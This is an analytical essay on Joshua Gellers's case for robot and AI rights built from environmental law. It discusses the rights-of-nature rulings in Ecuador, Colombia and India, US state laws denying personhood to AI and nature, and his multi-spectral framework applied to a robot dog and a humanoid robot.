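# Joshua Gellers's environmental-law case for robot and AI rights

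## The question Gellers asks and the concepts he uses

Joshua C. Gellers is a political scientist who argues that some robots could qualify for moral or legal rights, and he bases much of that argument on environmental law. He is a professor at the University of North Florida and, since early 2026, dean of its division for professional and adult education, according to the university's announcement, *Josh Gellers appointed as Professional and Lifelong Learning dean* (2026). His first book, *The Global Emergence of Constitutional Environmental Rights* (2017), was about why some countries write environmental rights into their constitutions and others don't. He later made his argument about robots briefly in a five-page conference paper, *Greening the Machine Question* (2020), and at length in his open-access book *Rights for Robots* (2021). The "machine question" is the philosopher David Gunkel's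 phrase for whether intelligent machines deserve moral consideration.

Gellers opens the book by asking whether robots can have rights, but soon narrows the question to "under what conditions might some robots be eligible for moral or legal rights". The word "some" allows different answers for a factory arm and a companion robot. "Moral or legal" separates two questions that he thinks much of the earlier debate wrongly conflated. He also says he will focus more on who could hold rights than on which rights they would hold.

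Two trends prompt Gellers's question. The first is that robots look and act more and more like people. His example is Sophia, a humanoid from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, to which Saudi Arabia granted a citizenship of sorts in 2017, a move critics called marketing or worse. The second is that legal systems have begun to recognise rights in things that aren't human. Ecuador devoted a chapter of its 2008 constitution to the rights of nature, and courts and legislatures in New Zealand, India and Colombia have recognised rights in particular rivers. Gellers expects the two trends to collide, but Sophia drew attention because it resembled a woman, while rivers gained rights without looking like people. If the second trend helps robots at all, it does so by showing that resemblance isn't required, which would make the first trend less important than it might seem.

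### What counts as a robot, and what counts as evidence

Gellers defines a robot as a nonhuman mechanical entity that runs on some form of AI. He distinguishes robots in six ways, taken from the roboticist Alan Winfield: whether they move, how people operate them (if people do), their shape, how they interact with humans, whether they learn, and what they are for. He deliberately defines AI loosely. He discusses Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine that can pass for a human counts as thinking, and John Searle's reply that manipulating symbols by rule isn't understanding, but he doesn't side with either. He requires only that a machine's processes or behaviour meet some standard of intelligence, human or ideal.

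In a footnote he adds that he will use "AI", "robots", "intelligent machines" and "artificial agents" interchangeably. This is convenient, but the definition requires a mechanical body, which a chatbot lacks. Some of the relational arguments he draws on also depend on physical presence and on movement that looks self-directed, so what holds for a robot dog may not apply to a language model.

Gellers draws mostly on philosophical texts and a comparison of court cases about animals and about nature. He also interviewed eight people who work on or around robots, six of them during two weeks in Tokyo in August 2019 and two by email. He says he is wary of drawing definitive conclusions from so few, which seems right. The interviews illustrate his argument, but it doesn't depend on them. For instance, the roboticists told him that consciousness has no common definition or that people understand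 it poorly, a point he had already made from the literature.

### Properties and relations

Philosophers who write about robot rights disagree mainly about where moral standing comes from. On the properties approach, a being has moral standing because of traits such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. On the relational approach, moral standing comes from how beings meet and live with one another.

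Gellers explains the contrast using David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining how. The properties camp reasons from "is" to "ought" by first finding out what the robot is and then deciding how to treat it. The relational camp reasons in the opposite direction, holding that once people enter into social relations with a thing, they already have obligations to it, whatever it turns out to be made of.

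Hume's gap is a difficulty for both camps, though. "This robot is conscious" implies "don't hurt it" only if one adds that nobody should hurt conscious beings, and "people treat this robot as a companion" needs a similar moral premise before it implies anything about how to treat the robot.

Both supporters and opponents of robot rights appeal to properties such as consciousness. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two co-authors deny robots moral rights because robots lack consciousness. B. C. Chao, whom Gellers also cites, would give legal rights to fully rational robots that had consciousness, intentionality and free will. The two sides could agree that rights depend on such properties and disagree only about whether robots might one day have them.

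The test is hard to run because nobody can observe another being's mental states. The philosopher John Danaher proposes a way round this, which he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that behaviour is the only evidence anyone ever has that another being is conscious, and that people already grant moral status to humans and animals on that evidence. A robot that behaves in an equivalent way should therefore get equivalent status. This is still a properties approach because moral status still depends on consciousness, though Danaher lowers the standard of proof.

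On the relational side, Mark Coeckelbergh argues that what matters is how a robot appears to people in a particular setting. The same humanoid can be a machine, a tool or a friend, depending on who meets it and how, and none of these is the real robot behind the appearances. He still considers a robot's properties, but only as they appear within the relationship. Gunkel goes further, drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to argue that meeting another being obliges us to respond before we know anything about its inner workings, and that we decide what it is only afterwards.

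Gellers leans towards the relational view but doesn't fully accept it. He objects that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel both seem to neglect the features that trigger a social response. There is good evidence that people unthinkingly apply social expectations to computers and televisions, but they treat Siri differently from a boulder, surely in part because of what Siri is like. So he wants to consider both a thing's characteristics and its context. He also thinks it is unhelpful to keep asking whether "is" or "ought" comes first, and asks instead what kind of personhood is at issue.

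### From personhood to rights

The book's second chapter maps the concepts in four stages. The first is an entity's properties, or the mechanisms through which humans relate to it. These bear on what kind of person the entity might be, which bears on its status, and that status bears on its rights.

| Kind of personhood | What it draws on | Status it bears on | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
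| Psychological | Sentience, self-consciousness, intentionality (having mental states that are about something) | Moral agent or moral patient | Moral rights and duties |
| Moral | Free will, rationality, responsibility | Moral agent or moral patient | Moral rights and duties |
| Legal | Capacity to be a subject of law, to hold rights and bear burdens | Legal subject or legal object | Legal rights and duties |
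| Relational | Kinship, animism, anthropomorphism, giving a thing a name or a face | None of its own; it comes before the other three | Whatever the other three open up |

A moral agent is responsible for what it does. A moral patient is something that others can wrong, whether or not it has duties itself. A healthy adult is both, and a newborn is only a patient. The law draws a different distinction, between legal subjects, which hold rights and duties, and legal objects, which are property.

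The last stage is more complicated than the table suggests, because "a right" can mean several things. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished these meanings. A right in the strict sense always places a duty on others. If one citizen has a right to vote, everyone else has a duty not to stop her. A privilege is weaker. Someone with the privilege of walking on a public beach does no wrong by walking there, but can't demand that anybody provide a beach. Hohfeld added powers, which let their holder change legal relations, and immunities, which protect against such changes. The philosopher Carl Wellman later worked out moral counterparts for the whole scheme. Granting robots some rights therefore doesn't require granting them all. The philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Gellers cites, suggests a more limited legal personhood for machines, with modest sets of rights and responsibilities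 that vary by the type of technology.

Gellers describes the links in his map as associational, not causal. The arrows show a logical order, and solid, dashed or dotted lines show how strongly he thinks two concepts go together. The map therefore can't be used to work out which rights a particular robot has. In the final chapter, he builds a separate tool, the "multi-spectral framework", to judge which kinds of personhood a particular machine might have.

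Gellers departs most from the usual discussion in the relational row, which he fills largely with ideas from outside Western philosophy. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, objects as well as people can have a spirit, and mourners have held funerals for hundreds of defunct Sony Aibo robot dogs before technicians took them apart for spares. But people raised in a tradition that allows for robot persons don't necessarily feel warmly towards robots. Gellers cites one survey that found Japanese and American academics about equally warm towards them, and another that found Japanese respondents more negative.

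He also makes the much larger claim that relational personhood underlies the other three kinds. He reasons that the traits on the psychological and moral lists are human traits, so an entity qualifies to the extent that humans can relate to it, and that the law makes companies and ships persons because this is useful to humans. This seems to conflate being similar to humans with living alongside them, as a dog or a care robot does. A clever octopus that no human has ever met resembles humans in its intelligence but doesn't live alongside them. Humans may well have drawn up the list of traits with themselves in mind, but it doesn't follow that sentience matters only because humans recognise it.

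The distinction between moral and legal rights is better supported. A moral right holds even if no statute mentions it, whereas a legal right exists because a legal system recognises it. Companies and ships have legal personhood but virtually no moral personhood. Nineteenth-century American admiralty courts treated the ship itself as the offender, so an injured party could seize it even when the owner was blameless. In the 1844 case of the brig *Malek Adhel*, Justice Joseph Story quoted an earlier judge's concession that inanimate matter commits no offence, but still held the ship liable.

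The reverse has also happened: the law denied standing to enslaved people, who had every trait on the moral list. Gellers borrows the legal theorist Visa Kurki's distinction between a rock, which conceptually lacks the capacity for rights, and a slave, who lacked it only legally. Much of the argument over robot rights depends on which of the two a robot is more like.

### What rights are for

Hohfeld's scheme describes what follows from having a right, but not who can have one (Hohfeld himself thought only humans could). Gellers turns to two rival theories to address the question of who can have rights.

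Under the will theory, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. A creditor, for example, can insist on payment or forgive the debt, and the right consists in that choice. Only beings capable of such choices can hold rights, which excludes infants, people in comas, animals and rivers. A sufficiently advanced humanoid robot might have a stronger claim than a chimpanzee, because it could ask for rights on its own behalf, which Gellers observes neither animals nor nature have done. But he dislikes the theory because, like the properties approach, it depends on mental traits, and experts don't agree on which traits are necessary or how to detect them.

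On the interest theory, rights protect interests that are important enough to put other people under a duty, so infants can have rights. Gellers sorts views about whose interests count by whether they include nonhuman interests and whether they assign interests to individuals or to larger wholes. He finds the most promise in the view that nonhuman interests count and that wholes can have them. On this view, an ecosystem has an interest in its own integrity and stability. Anything that helps sustain a social and ecological system might then hold rights, and he sees no reason in principle to exclude machines.

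That last step looks too quick. Gellers himself rejects a human-centred version of the same idea, in which people look after ecosystems because they need natural resources. He says such indirect concern gives the ecosystem no rights. But protecting a robot because the wider system needs it is also indirect concern. If the interest belongs to the whole system, the right most naturally belongs to the system too, and the robot's position is closer to that of a fish ladder in a dam. Gellers needs some further reason to give the robot a right of its own.

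Legal personhood requires less than psychological or moral personhood, and it does not require a mind. The Whanganui River in New Zealand has no thoughts, feelings or will, so it does not meet the table's psychological or moral criteria, and nobody can hold it responsible for a flood. Under the will theory, it can have rights only if a human guardian makes choices for it. A legislature can still declare it a legal person. It then becomes a legal subject, other people owe it duties (such as not poisoning it), and someone can go to court in its name. This requires a rule, an interest that people can describe, and a human with the authority to speak for it.

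Gellers opens the chapter with a line from the philosopher John Dewey: "'person' signifies what law makes it signify". If Dewey was right, a parliament could make a robot a legal person whether or not it was conscious. It is harder to say whether a parliament would have a good reason to, as there was for the Whanganui River, which Māori communities regarded as kin long before the law made it a person.

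## The argument from the rights of nature

Before he gets to rivers, Gellers spends a chapter on animals, and it leaves him doubtful that robots could follow them. American courts have refused to treat chimpanzees as legal persons, in one New York case because chimpanzees can't bear duties, and philosophers still disagree about which animal traits matter. Rivers and glaciers look more promising to him, since they have gained rights in several countries without anybody showing that they think or feel. He doesn't number the premises of his fourth chapter, but they come to roughly this:

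1. The law already gives rights to entities that have no minds.
2. It does so when society needs it to, without first proving that the entity has morally relevant traits.
3. The environment includes what humans build, so the line between natural and artificial can't exclude machines.

Therefore robots could be legal persons. Whether the law has any reason to make them so is a separate question.

### What it means for a river to hold a right

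The modern legal version of the idea dates from 1972, when the American law professor Christopher Stone published "Should Trees Have Standing?" and proposed legal rights for forests, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. As Gellers summarises him, Stone set four conditions for a thing to hold legal rights. A public body must be willing to review actions that threaten the thing, the thing must be able to bring a case, the court must consider injury to the thing itself, and the remedy must benefit it.

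Suppose a factory poisons a river and a farmer downstream sues. The court awards him damages for his dead cattle, and the factory may find it cheaper to keep paying than to stop polluting. If the river itself holds the right, a guardian sues in its name, the court counts the dead fish even if they were of no use to anyone, and the damages are spent on cleaning the water.

If somebody smashes a delivery robot today, the owner sues for the owner's loss. Under Stone's conditions, a guardian would sue instead, and the court would have to work out what injury the robot had suffered and what would benefit it. A river would fairly clearly benefit from cleaner water and a fuller flow. The robot would presumably benefit from being restored to working order, but the owner decided what counts as working order and could change it with a software update.

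Stone's article reached the Supreme Court almost at once because the staff of his law review deliberately placed it in a special issue that Justice William O. Douglas was to review. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, had sued over a development in California's Mineral King Valley, and the Court held that the club lacked standing because it hadn't shown a particular injury of its own. Douglas dissented, writing that the case should be named *Mineral King v. Morton*, with the valley as plaintiff. He argued that courts already treated ships and corporations as persons when that was convenient, and that people with a meaningful relation to a river should be able to speak for it.

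A dissent is not binding, and according to the law professor Matthew Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), American law still recognises no things as persons except corporations and ships. Gellers was also not the first to apply Stone's idea to machines. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes that McNally and Inayatullah quoted Stone at length in 1988. Gellers adds court rulings issued since then.

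### Four rulings

| Case | Complaint | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler (Ecuador, 2011) | Road builders dumped rock in the Vilcabamba River, narrowing it and causing floods | The constitution's rights of nature; harm to future generations; humans as part of nature | A provincial court granted an injunction and held the provincial government liable |
| Atrato River (Colombia, 2016) | Illegal mining and logging polluted a river that Indigenous and Afro-descendant communities rely on | The constitution, treaties and "biocultural rights", meaning communities' rights to look after their lands by their own customs | The Constitutional Court found nature to be a subject of rights |
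| Ganges and Yamuna (India, 2017) | Two states failed to appoint members to a board for protecting the Ganges | The rivers are sacred to Hindus and sustain communities; the idea of a legal person can grow with society's needs | The High Court of Uttarakhand declared both rivers legal persons |
| Glaciers (India, 2017) | A lawyer asked the same court to give glaciers and other natural features the same status | Climate change; duties to later generations; New Zealand's law making Te Urewera, a former national park, a legal entity | The court declared glaciers, lakes, forests, air and springs legal persons |

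These cases support the claim that the law gives rights to mindless things, since nobody in them argued that a river could think. But Gellers says four cases are too few for general conclusions. He also notes that the plaintiffs were reacting to damage already done, that the complaints arose from harm to people as well as to nature, and that each court drew on its own country's constitution or religion. He sees a further problem, which he calls the Anthropocene dilemma after the proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the whole Earth. Humans are supposed to give up their place at the centre of the law, but only humans can go to court to bring that about.

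The Latin American courts spoke of rights, while the Indian court spoke of persons. Whether this difference matters depends on what a legal person is, and Liebman sets out two theories. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person. The philosopher Richard Tur called personhood in this sense an "empty slot" for whatever the law puts there. Visa Kurki's "bundle theory" treats personhood as a cluster of features, such as being able to sue, owning property and not being property oneself. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. Anti-cruelty laws protect animals' interests, for instance, but judges don't regard animals as persons. If Kurki is right, a river or a robot could have some rights without being a person, and the Ecuadorian and Colombian rulings give less support to a conclusion about legal persons than the Indian ones do.

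Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems*, argue that the legal person in the river cases is an organisation, not the river itself. This organisation, they say, exists in relation to a group of humans and has rights and duties concerning the river. They distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates, from human beings, whose rights rest on facts about their nature and whom the law merely recognises. They reason that a legal body can create or end a fictional person but can't do either to a river. They take a similar view of lawsuits against ships, which let a court reach an absent or unknown owner without giving the ship any standing.

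The point about ending a river's existence is weaker than it looks. A legislature can't create a valley, but it can make the valley a national park and later reverse that, and the status belongs to the valley itself. Personhood could be the same kind of status, and the Uttarakhand judges plainly thought they were giving it to the rivers. But Alexander and colleagues are right that some human decides what is good for the river, hires the lawyer and spends the money. A robot with this kind of personhood would also need a human to act for it, and that human might well work for the company that sold it. Gellers considers such arrangements in his chapter on animals, where he suggests that people could form an association on behalf of robots, or that the law could treat robots as minors with human guardians.

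### What society needs, and from whom

The Uttarakhand court held that the law could make "any entity" a juristic person, even "objects or things", if society needed it. Gellers concludes that the Indian cases "unequivocally support" legal personhood for intelligent machines, provided society needs it.

The court's precedents support Gellers's argument more than he points out. The judges recognised the rivers as legal persons by analogy with religious idols, which older Indian decisions had already treated as persons. Idols are mindless artefacts, so a robot would be closer to the original case than the Ganges is.

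Idols became legal persons because worshippers had a faith that they wanted the law to protect. Any entity, even a parking meter, could be a legal person, but that possibility is not a reason to make it one. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) similarly describes legal personhood as an elastic concept that legal systems use when they find it beneficial, with no agreed conditions for granting it. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) leaves open whether personhood depends on moral worth, sentience or only the capacity to take part usefully in the legal order.

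Courts have considered morally relevant traits when the claimant had them. *Karnail Singh* (2019) began with truck drivers convicted of taking 29 cows out of the Indian state of Haryana. The Punjab and Haryana High Court declared the entire animal kingdom to be legal entities with rights, and made all the state's citizens their guardians. The judges cited religion and ecological destruction, but also evidence of animals' emotions, intelligence and self-awareness. In Colombia in 2017, Judge Luis Armando Tolosa ordered a zoo to return a spectacled bear named Chucho to a nature reserve. He relied partly on the bear's sentience, and argued that a being can have rights without having duties. The claim that legal rights don't depend on proof of morally relevant traits therefore fits rivers better than the law in general.

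In the Atrato case, giving rights to the river was a way to protect the clean water, food and way of life that the communities stood to lose. The practical proposals for robot personhood are mostly about who is responsible when robots cause harm. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status under which the most advanced robots might be "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. Liebman likewise finds that the pragmatic case for AI personhood is about duties, because it can be hard to say who should answer for a system whose decisions are opaque even to its makers. He also raises the worry that personhood might shield those makers from liability. A pedestrian injured by a robot needs somebody who can pay, which might justify a fund in the robot's name but doesn't justify protecting the robot. A river gets rights because people want to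 stop others from harming it, and Gellers doesn't identify a comparable need for robots.

### Why ecosystems might include machines

Environmental ethics may supply the reason if need doesn't. Gellers compares two theories that value nature for its own sake. One of them, biocentrism, holds that every individual living thing has worth of its own. He takes it mainly from the philosopher Paul Taylor, who argued that plants and animals each pursue a good of their own, and that humans therefore have duties towards them. Taylor reserved moral rights for humans but allowed legal rights for plants and animals. He considered machines that regulate themselves and pursue goals, but excluded them because their goals come from their programmers. In a footnote, he left open whether to include machines that might one day function as human brains do.

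Stone returned to the subject in 1987 and questioned whether this would exclude machines for long, since the outputs of complex programs are increasingly hard to predict from what any programmer intended. But a machine can be unpredictable without having a good of its own. A slot machine's owner can't predict the next result, yet nobody thinks the machine is better off when it pays out.

Ecocentrism holds that the whole ecosystem matters morally, including its non-living parts. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold judged actions by whether they help keep the community of living things whole, stable and beautiful. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who named the deep ecology movement, counted rivers and landscapes as alive in a broad sense and held that all living beings have a right to live. When their interests conflict, Naess considered how vital each interest is and how near each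 being is to us, including how close we feel to it.

Gellers bases his case for machines on this rule. He suggests that an entity might qualify for a right to live if it has cultural significance, could stop functioning under some threat, and is lifelike enough for people to care whether it continues. He admits that getting from ecocentrism to rights for inorganic things takes "creative interpretation".

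Gellers uses nearness to decide which beings have a right to live, whereas Naess used it to settle conflicts between beings that already had that right. This also makes being lifelike a qualification for rights again, although rivers gained theirs without it. Leopold's standard may well count against machines too. A robot consists largely of mined metal and plastic, runs on electricity and ends up as waste, so the surrounding ecosystem would often do better without it.

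According to *The History of AI Rights Research*, Kaufman argued in *Environmental Ethics* in 1994 that either machines have interests, as plants and ecosystems do, or a mind is necessary for moral standing. Environmentalists who grant standing to a mindless wetland then have to explain why a mindless machine is different. A biocentrist can answer, with Taylor, that the reeds pursue their own good, while the machine serves someone else's. An ecocentrist can answer that the wetland is the community that matters, and the machine is at most a part of it. Both answers are open to dispute, but neither requires a wetland to have a mind.

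### The line between natural and artificial

A simpler objection is that machines aren't part of nature. Gellers answers it using critical environmental law, a school of legal thought that rejects the divide between humans and nature and removes humans from the centre of law. His main source is the legal theorist Andreas Philippopoulos-Mihalopoulos, who describes the world as shifting "assemblages" of human, natural and technological things. In his account, nothing is at the centre, and everything is vulnerable simply because it is there and exposed to harm. Gellers also draws on New Materialism, the view that all matter has some agency, for the claim that no meaningful line divides organic from inorganic matter.

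The philosopher Steven Vogel argues that humans have changed the planet so much that the environment people live in is always a built one. He adds that artefacts have effects their makers never anticipated, so we can't use human intention to distinguish them from natural things.

Vogel is persuasive against anyone who thinks nature means places people haven't touched. A reservoir or a grazed hillside is part of the environment on any useful definition. But altered landscapes still differ somewhat from machines. Gellers himself cites the philosopher Keekok Lee, who holds that how artificial a thing is depends on its materials and how much human effort went into it. If everyone vanished tomorrow, a dammed river would keep flowing in some form, while a robot's charging dock would soon stop working.

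The more abstract theories have a different problem in that they include too much. If all matter has agency and whatever is present is vulnerable, then toasters and landfill have agency and are vulnerable too. Gellers asks when *some* robots might qualify for rights, and he can't use these theories to identify which ones. For that he relies on his multi-spectral framework and a critical environmental ethic of his own, which covers vulnerable entities whether natural or made.

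Gellers finds that none of the four rulings he compares redefined nature to include the built environment. He thinks this may not matter in practice, because a court that can make any entity a person doesn't have to call it natural first. That seems right, but it means that redefining nature adds little to the legal argument. Robots could already be persons under the Indian doctrine, and if courts reject that doctrine, no ruling in the chapter supports extending personhood to machines.

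### What became of the precedents

The Uttarakhand government challenged the Ganges ruling, and in July 2017 India's Supreme Court blocked it, agreeing that the declaration was "legally unsustainable". Gellers reports this in the chapter's last endnote and calls the ruling overturned, but other accounts describe the order as a stay, which suspends a ruling during an appeal. Either way, the Supreme Court's order belongs in the main text, because his strongest claim about machines rests on the Indian cases, and the Glaciers judges took their definition of a juristic person from the Ganges ruling.

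Gellers is more open about Chucho's case. Colombia's Supreme Court reversed the order a month later, and the Constitutional Court upheld the reversal seven to two in early 2020. The Constitutional Court's president said that Colombian law did not recognize an animal's right to freedom.

The wider record since then is mixed. Liebman counts six countries with some form of rights for nature, along with about seven tribal nations and fifty municipalities in the United States. Courts have hardly tested the American provisions, though a federal court struck down one in Toledo, Ohio, in 2020. The highest courts of New York (2022) and Colorado (2025) refused to treat elephants as persons, while an Argentine court declared a cougar a "subject of rights". It is hard to see a steady trend here that robots might join, though none of this shows that a river can't be a legal person.

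### State laws against both

Some American legislators have also grouped nature with AI, in order to deny rights to both. In 2020, Florida barred its local governments from recognising rights of nature. Idaho went further in 2022 with a law denying personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". According to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) page, the bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March. The law does not affect the personhood of companies and municipalities. An earlier draft lacked that exception and referred to "animals", a term that could include humans.

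Utah followed in 2024 with a law excluding eleven categories from legal personhood, including AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. It binds courts and local governments as well as the legislature, so it blocks the route taken in the river cases. Opponents at the hearings included campaigners who wanted legal personhood for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, sued in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills. North Dakota's 2023 bill would have denied personhood even to corporations, but lawmakers replaced the ban with a general definition of "person".

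These laws support part of Gellers's argument. Legislators who accept corporate personhood can't object to personhood for rivers or robots merely because they aren't human. When an Idaho senator pointed out the inconsistency, the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, replied only that the bill didn't threaten corporate personhood. But the laws also show that social need can work against robots, because a legislature that may grant personhood on grounds of usefulness may also refuse it on those grounds.

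The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, defended the bill as protecting "the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology". On this view, rivers and robots belong together because people own them or want to use them, and personhood would interfere with that. This connection is more concrete than a shared vulnerability, and it doesn't depend on any theory of matter.

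Linking robot rights to the rights of nature may also harm rivers. *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, an Associated Press report in East Idaho News, said the bill aimed to block efforts to strengthen environmental protection through personhood. Yet one of Nichols's examples was a planned robot brothel in Houston whose machines, she said, were about to get workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed such rights. Nichols also said that Sandra, an orangutan whose case Gellers discusses, kept her personhood when she moved from Argentina to Florida, although an Argentine appeal court had already vacated it. The robot brothel example made personhood sound absurd, and the resulting law also bars personhood for Idaho's rivers.

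A ban on personhood may not rule out every right, however. During the Utah debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. Utah's law may leave little room for such a right, because it defines personhood as the legal rights and obligations of a person. Idaho's law doesn't define personhood. On Kurki's bundle theory, Idaho could still give a river or a robot particular protections, much as it already protects animals from cruelty, as long as those protections didn't together amount to personhood.

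## The framework for judging personhood, applied to two robots

Gellers can't use theories that count every vulnerable thing to decide which robots should have rights, so in his last chapter he sets out a way to judge machines case by case. He first looks for a single test that would settle the matter. The mental properties fail mostly because experts disagree about how to define or detect them. Intentionality, for instance, could cover a potted plant growing towards a window, a computer opponent in a video game and a student revising for an exam. Dignity is the least useful test, because people usually define it as something only humans have.

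He then assesses three relational mechanisms, or ways in which nonhuman things come to matter to people. Societal need, which the Indian courts relied on, is flexible because a court can use it to respond to a new problem. But Gellers thinks it works too late, because judges extended personhood only after someone had harmed the animals or rivers. He also worries that unelected judges would be deciding what society needs, though this objection applies only to courts. A legislature can also grant personhood, as New Zealand's parliament did for the Whanganui River.

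Anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in nonhumans, is well studied and occurs in almost every culture. It varies a lot from person to person and is stronger toward things that look human. Gellers discusses the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 hypothesis that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike until, just short of full likeness, affection turns to revulsion. Attempts to confirm the hypothesis have had mixed results, but if Mori was right, a robot could lose moral standing because its maker gave it a more humanlike face.

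Gellers sees great potential in kinship, because it depends least on resemblance to humans. Māori tradition, for example, holds that spirits inhabit animals, land and plants, and that people and their environment must look after each other. The weakness is that legal borders don't match cultural ones, so a judge may not know whose idea of kinship to apply. Two of the traditions Gellers describes could differ over AI. The Cree circle of kinship can include inanimate things, but AI may be a hard case because it seems unnatural, whereas Lakota thought can find spirits in the minerals that make up a computer. Gellers adds that judges from outside such traditions may fall back on human-centred habits.

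### Six criteria without thresholds

Since no single test works, Gellers combines several. He calls the framework "multi-spectral" because he wants each factor to vary in strength and importance from case to case. He also adopts Coeckelbergh's idea that the relevant properties are those that appear to "us" in a particular social and ecological setting, where "us" can include nonhumans.

| Criterion | What it covers | Personhood it serves |
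|---|---|---|
| Mentality | Consciousness, intentionality, sentience | Psychological |
| Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility, will | Moral |
| Capacity | Ability to hold rights, burdens and entitlements | Legal |
| Utility | Practical reasons for making the entity a legal person | Legal |
| Contextuality | How far the entity is part of a social world and an ecosystem, and how its members relate | Relational |
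| Physicality | What the entity is made of and how it appears to others in context | Relational |

Gellers says there are no minimum conditions for any kind of personhood, and his diagram marks each of the six criteria with a plus and a minus sign, not a threshold. A robot with little apparent mentality might still qualify on other grounds. This avoids the problem with a strict rationality test, which infants would fail. But without a minimum score or a rule for weighing the criteria against each other, an assessor can't show that a vending machine doesn't qualify.

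The capacity criterion is circular. To decide whether a robot can be a legal person, and so hold rights, an assessor must check whether it can hold rights. Gellers partly avoids this by noting that capacity often depends on autonomy, consciousness and rationality, but he has just found those properties too hard to define or detect.

### From the questions to the rights

Gellers gives an assessor six questions, though he allows her to take them in a different order:

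1. Is the issue psychological or moral personhood, or legal personhood?
2. What properties does the entity appear to have to those who deal with it?
3. How important are those properties in this setting?
4. How do the parties relate to each other and to their environment?
5. How far do the social and ecological settings extend?
6. Given all this, what conduct should the parties expect from one another?

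On the moral route, the assessor considers how people perceive the robot and what their encounter with it is like. Her answer determines whether the robot is likely to have relational personhood, which affects its claim to moral personhood. If the robot qualifies as a moral person, she considers whether it is responsible for its actions independently of its programmers and users. If it is, it may be a moral agent, and if not, it is probably a moral patient. The robot's moral rights depend on whether it is an agent or a patient.

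The legal route relies on capacity and utility, and either may be enough if the robot has sufficient amounts of it. Context matters here too, including how long and how close the relationship has been. Gellers then considers which legal rights the robot should have. He skips the usual step of deciding whether it is a legal subject or object because his ethic doesn't recognise that distinction. A judge would find that step harder to skip because current law treats the robot as property.

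The *critical environmental ethic* is meant for deciding what those rights should contain. It treats humans, nature and technology as parts of one connected whole, and covers everything vulnerable within it. It often protects a group whose members can't sensibly be separated, such as a bear and its habitat. It gives Indigenous and other non-Western ideas equal standing with Western ones, and calls for attention to inequality and power. Humans still have a special obligation to protect the rest, since only they can deliberately make the world kinder. The ethic treats rights with caution, as a human-centred Western invention, but allows for extending them.

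Gellers sums this up by rewriting Aldo Leopold's rule. In his version, an action is right when it tends to deliver "inclusion, compassion, and resilience" to everything present, and wrong when it tends otherwise. *Compassion* is difficult to apply to robots because it is usually a response to suffering. Gellers doesn't say whether a robot can suffer or whether the word can mean something else here, so an assessor has to decide.

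### Fi-Do and Pat

An elderly woman who lives alone buys a robot dog and names it Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She has lost much of her sight to cataracts, but she hears well and talks to Fi-Do all day. It barks back and cuddles up to her on the couch. While she is out buying groceries, a burglar takes several valuables, including Fi-Do's expensive charging station. She can't recharge the robot, so it stops working.

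Pat is a humanoid sex robot. Its owner, a lonely human, has come to love it and often takes it out in public as a companion. One day on the subway, full of self-pity after failing to perform sexually the night before, the owner hits Pat across the face. The passengers are horrified, and some think Pat is human until the authorities arrive.

Gellers works through the two cases in prose. Sorted by criterion, his remarks come to this:

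| Criterion | Fi-Do | Pat |
|---|---|---|
| Mentality | The owner hears a yelp when it hits a wall, so sentience may seem more evident to her than intentionality | How conscious it seems to the owner and the passengers |
| Autonomy | Not discussed | How intelligent it seems to them |
| Capacity | To be analysed | Depends on evidence of psychological and moral properties |
| Utility | Deterring burglars who prey on the elderly; encouraging humane treatment of robots and live animals | Strengthening norms against domestic violence |
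| Contextuality | It has a name, keeps her company and needs charging; her society may value dogs and technology spiritually | The relationship, the owner's power over Pat, and the public setting |
| Physicality | Not discussed | Silicone, steel and plastic; possible Indigenous claims of kinship through the raw materials |

The table lists many considerations but doesn't combine them into a verdict. Gellers asks whether Fi-Do has rights and whether the burglar violated them, but answers neither question. He says that legislators or judges could specify any rights Fi-Do might have. He warns that his tools are "menus, not quadratic equations", but anyone who uses them still has to reach a decision.

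Gellers is firmer in Pat's case, at least about the owner, whose behaviour he calls unjust and unethical. He also says that the owner's conduct would influence the judgement about Pat's personhood, which seems backwards. The blow could have wronged Pat only if Pat was already the kind of thing that someone can wrong. If it was wrong because it frightened the passengers or made the owner crueller, it has no bearing on Pat's status.

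### Whose perception counts

Two careful assessors could easily disagree about Pat. One might give most weight to the passengers, who saw what looked like a person being hit, and the other to the owner, who knows what Pat is and loves it anyway. Gellers expects observers to weigh qualities differently, with consciousness mattering more to some and intelligence to others. These differences would make judgements inconsistent, which was one of his own objections to anthropomorphism.

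Such a disagreement arose in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell thought such systems only mimic how people speak, but saw Lemoine's view as a sign of a growing divide. She reasoned that if one person perceives consciousness today, more will later.

Gellers could reply that courts often weigh many factors without a formula, as when they decide which parent a child should live with. He takes *Karnail Singh*, the Indian ruling on animals, as a model of this mixed method. But the comparison with custody cases is limited, because judges in those cases all aim to serve the child's welfare, even when they disagree about how. Assessors using Gellers's criteria have no such shared aim, so one might look for a being that can suffer and the other for a relationship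 worth protecting.

### Explaining the cases without robot rights

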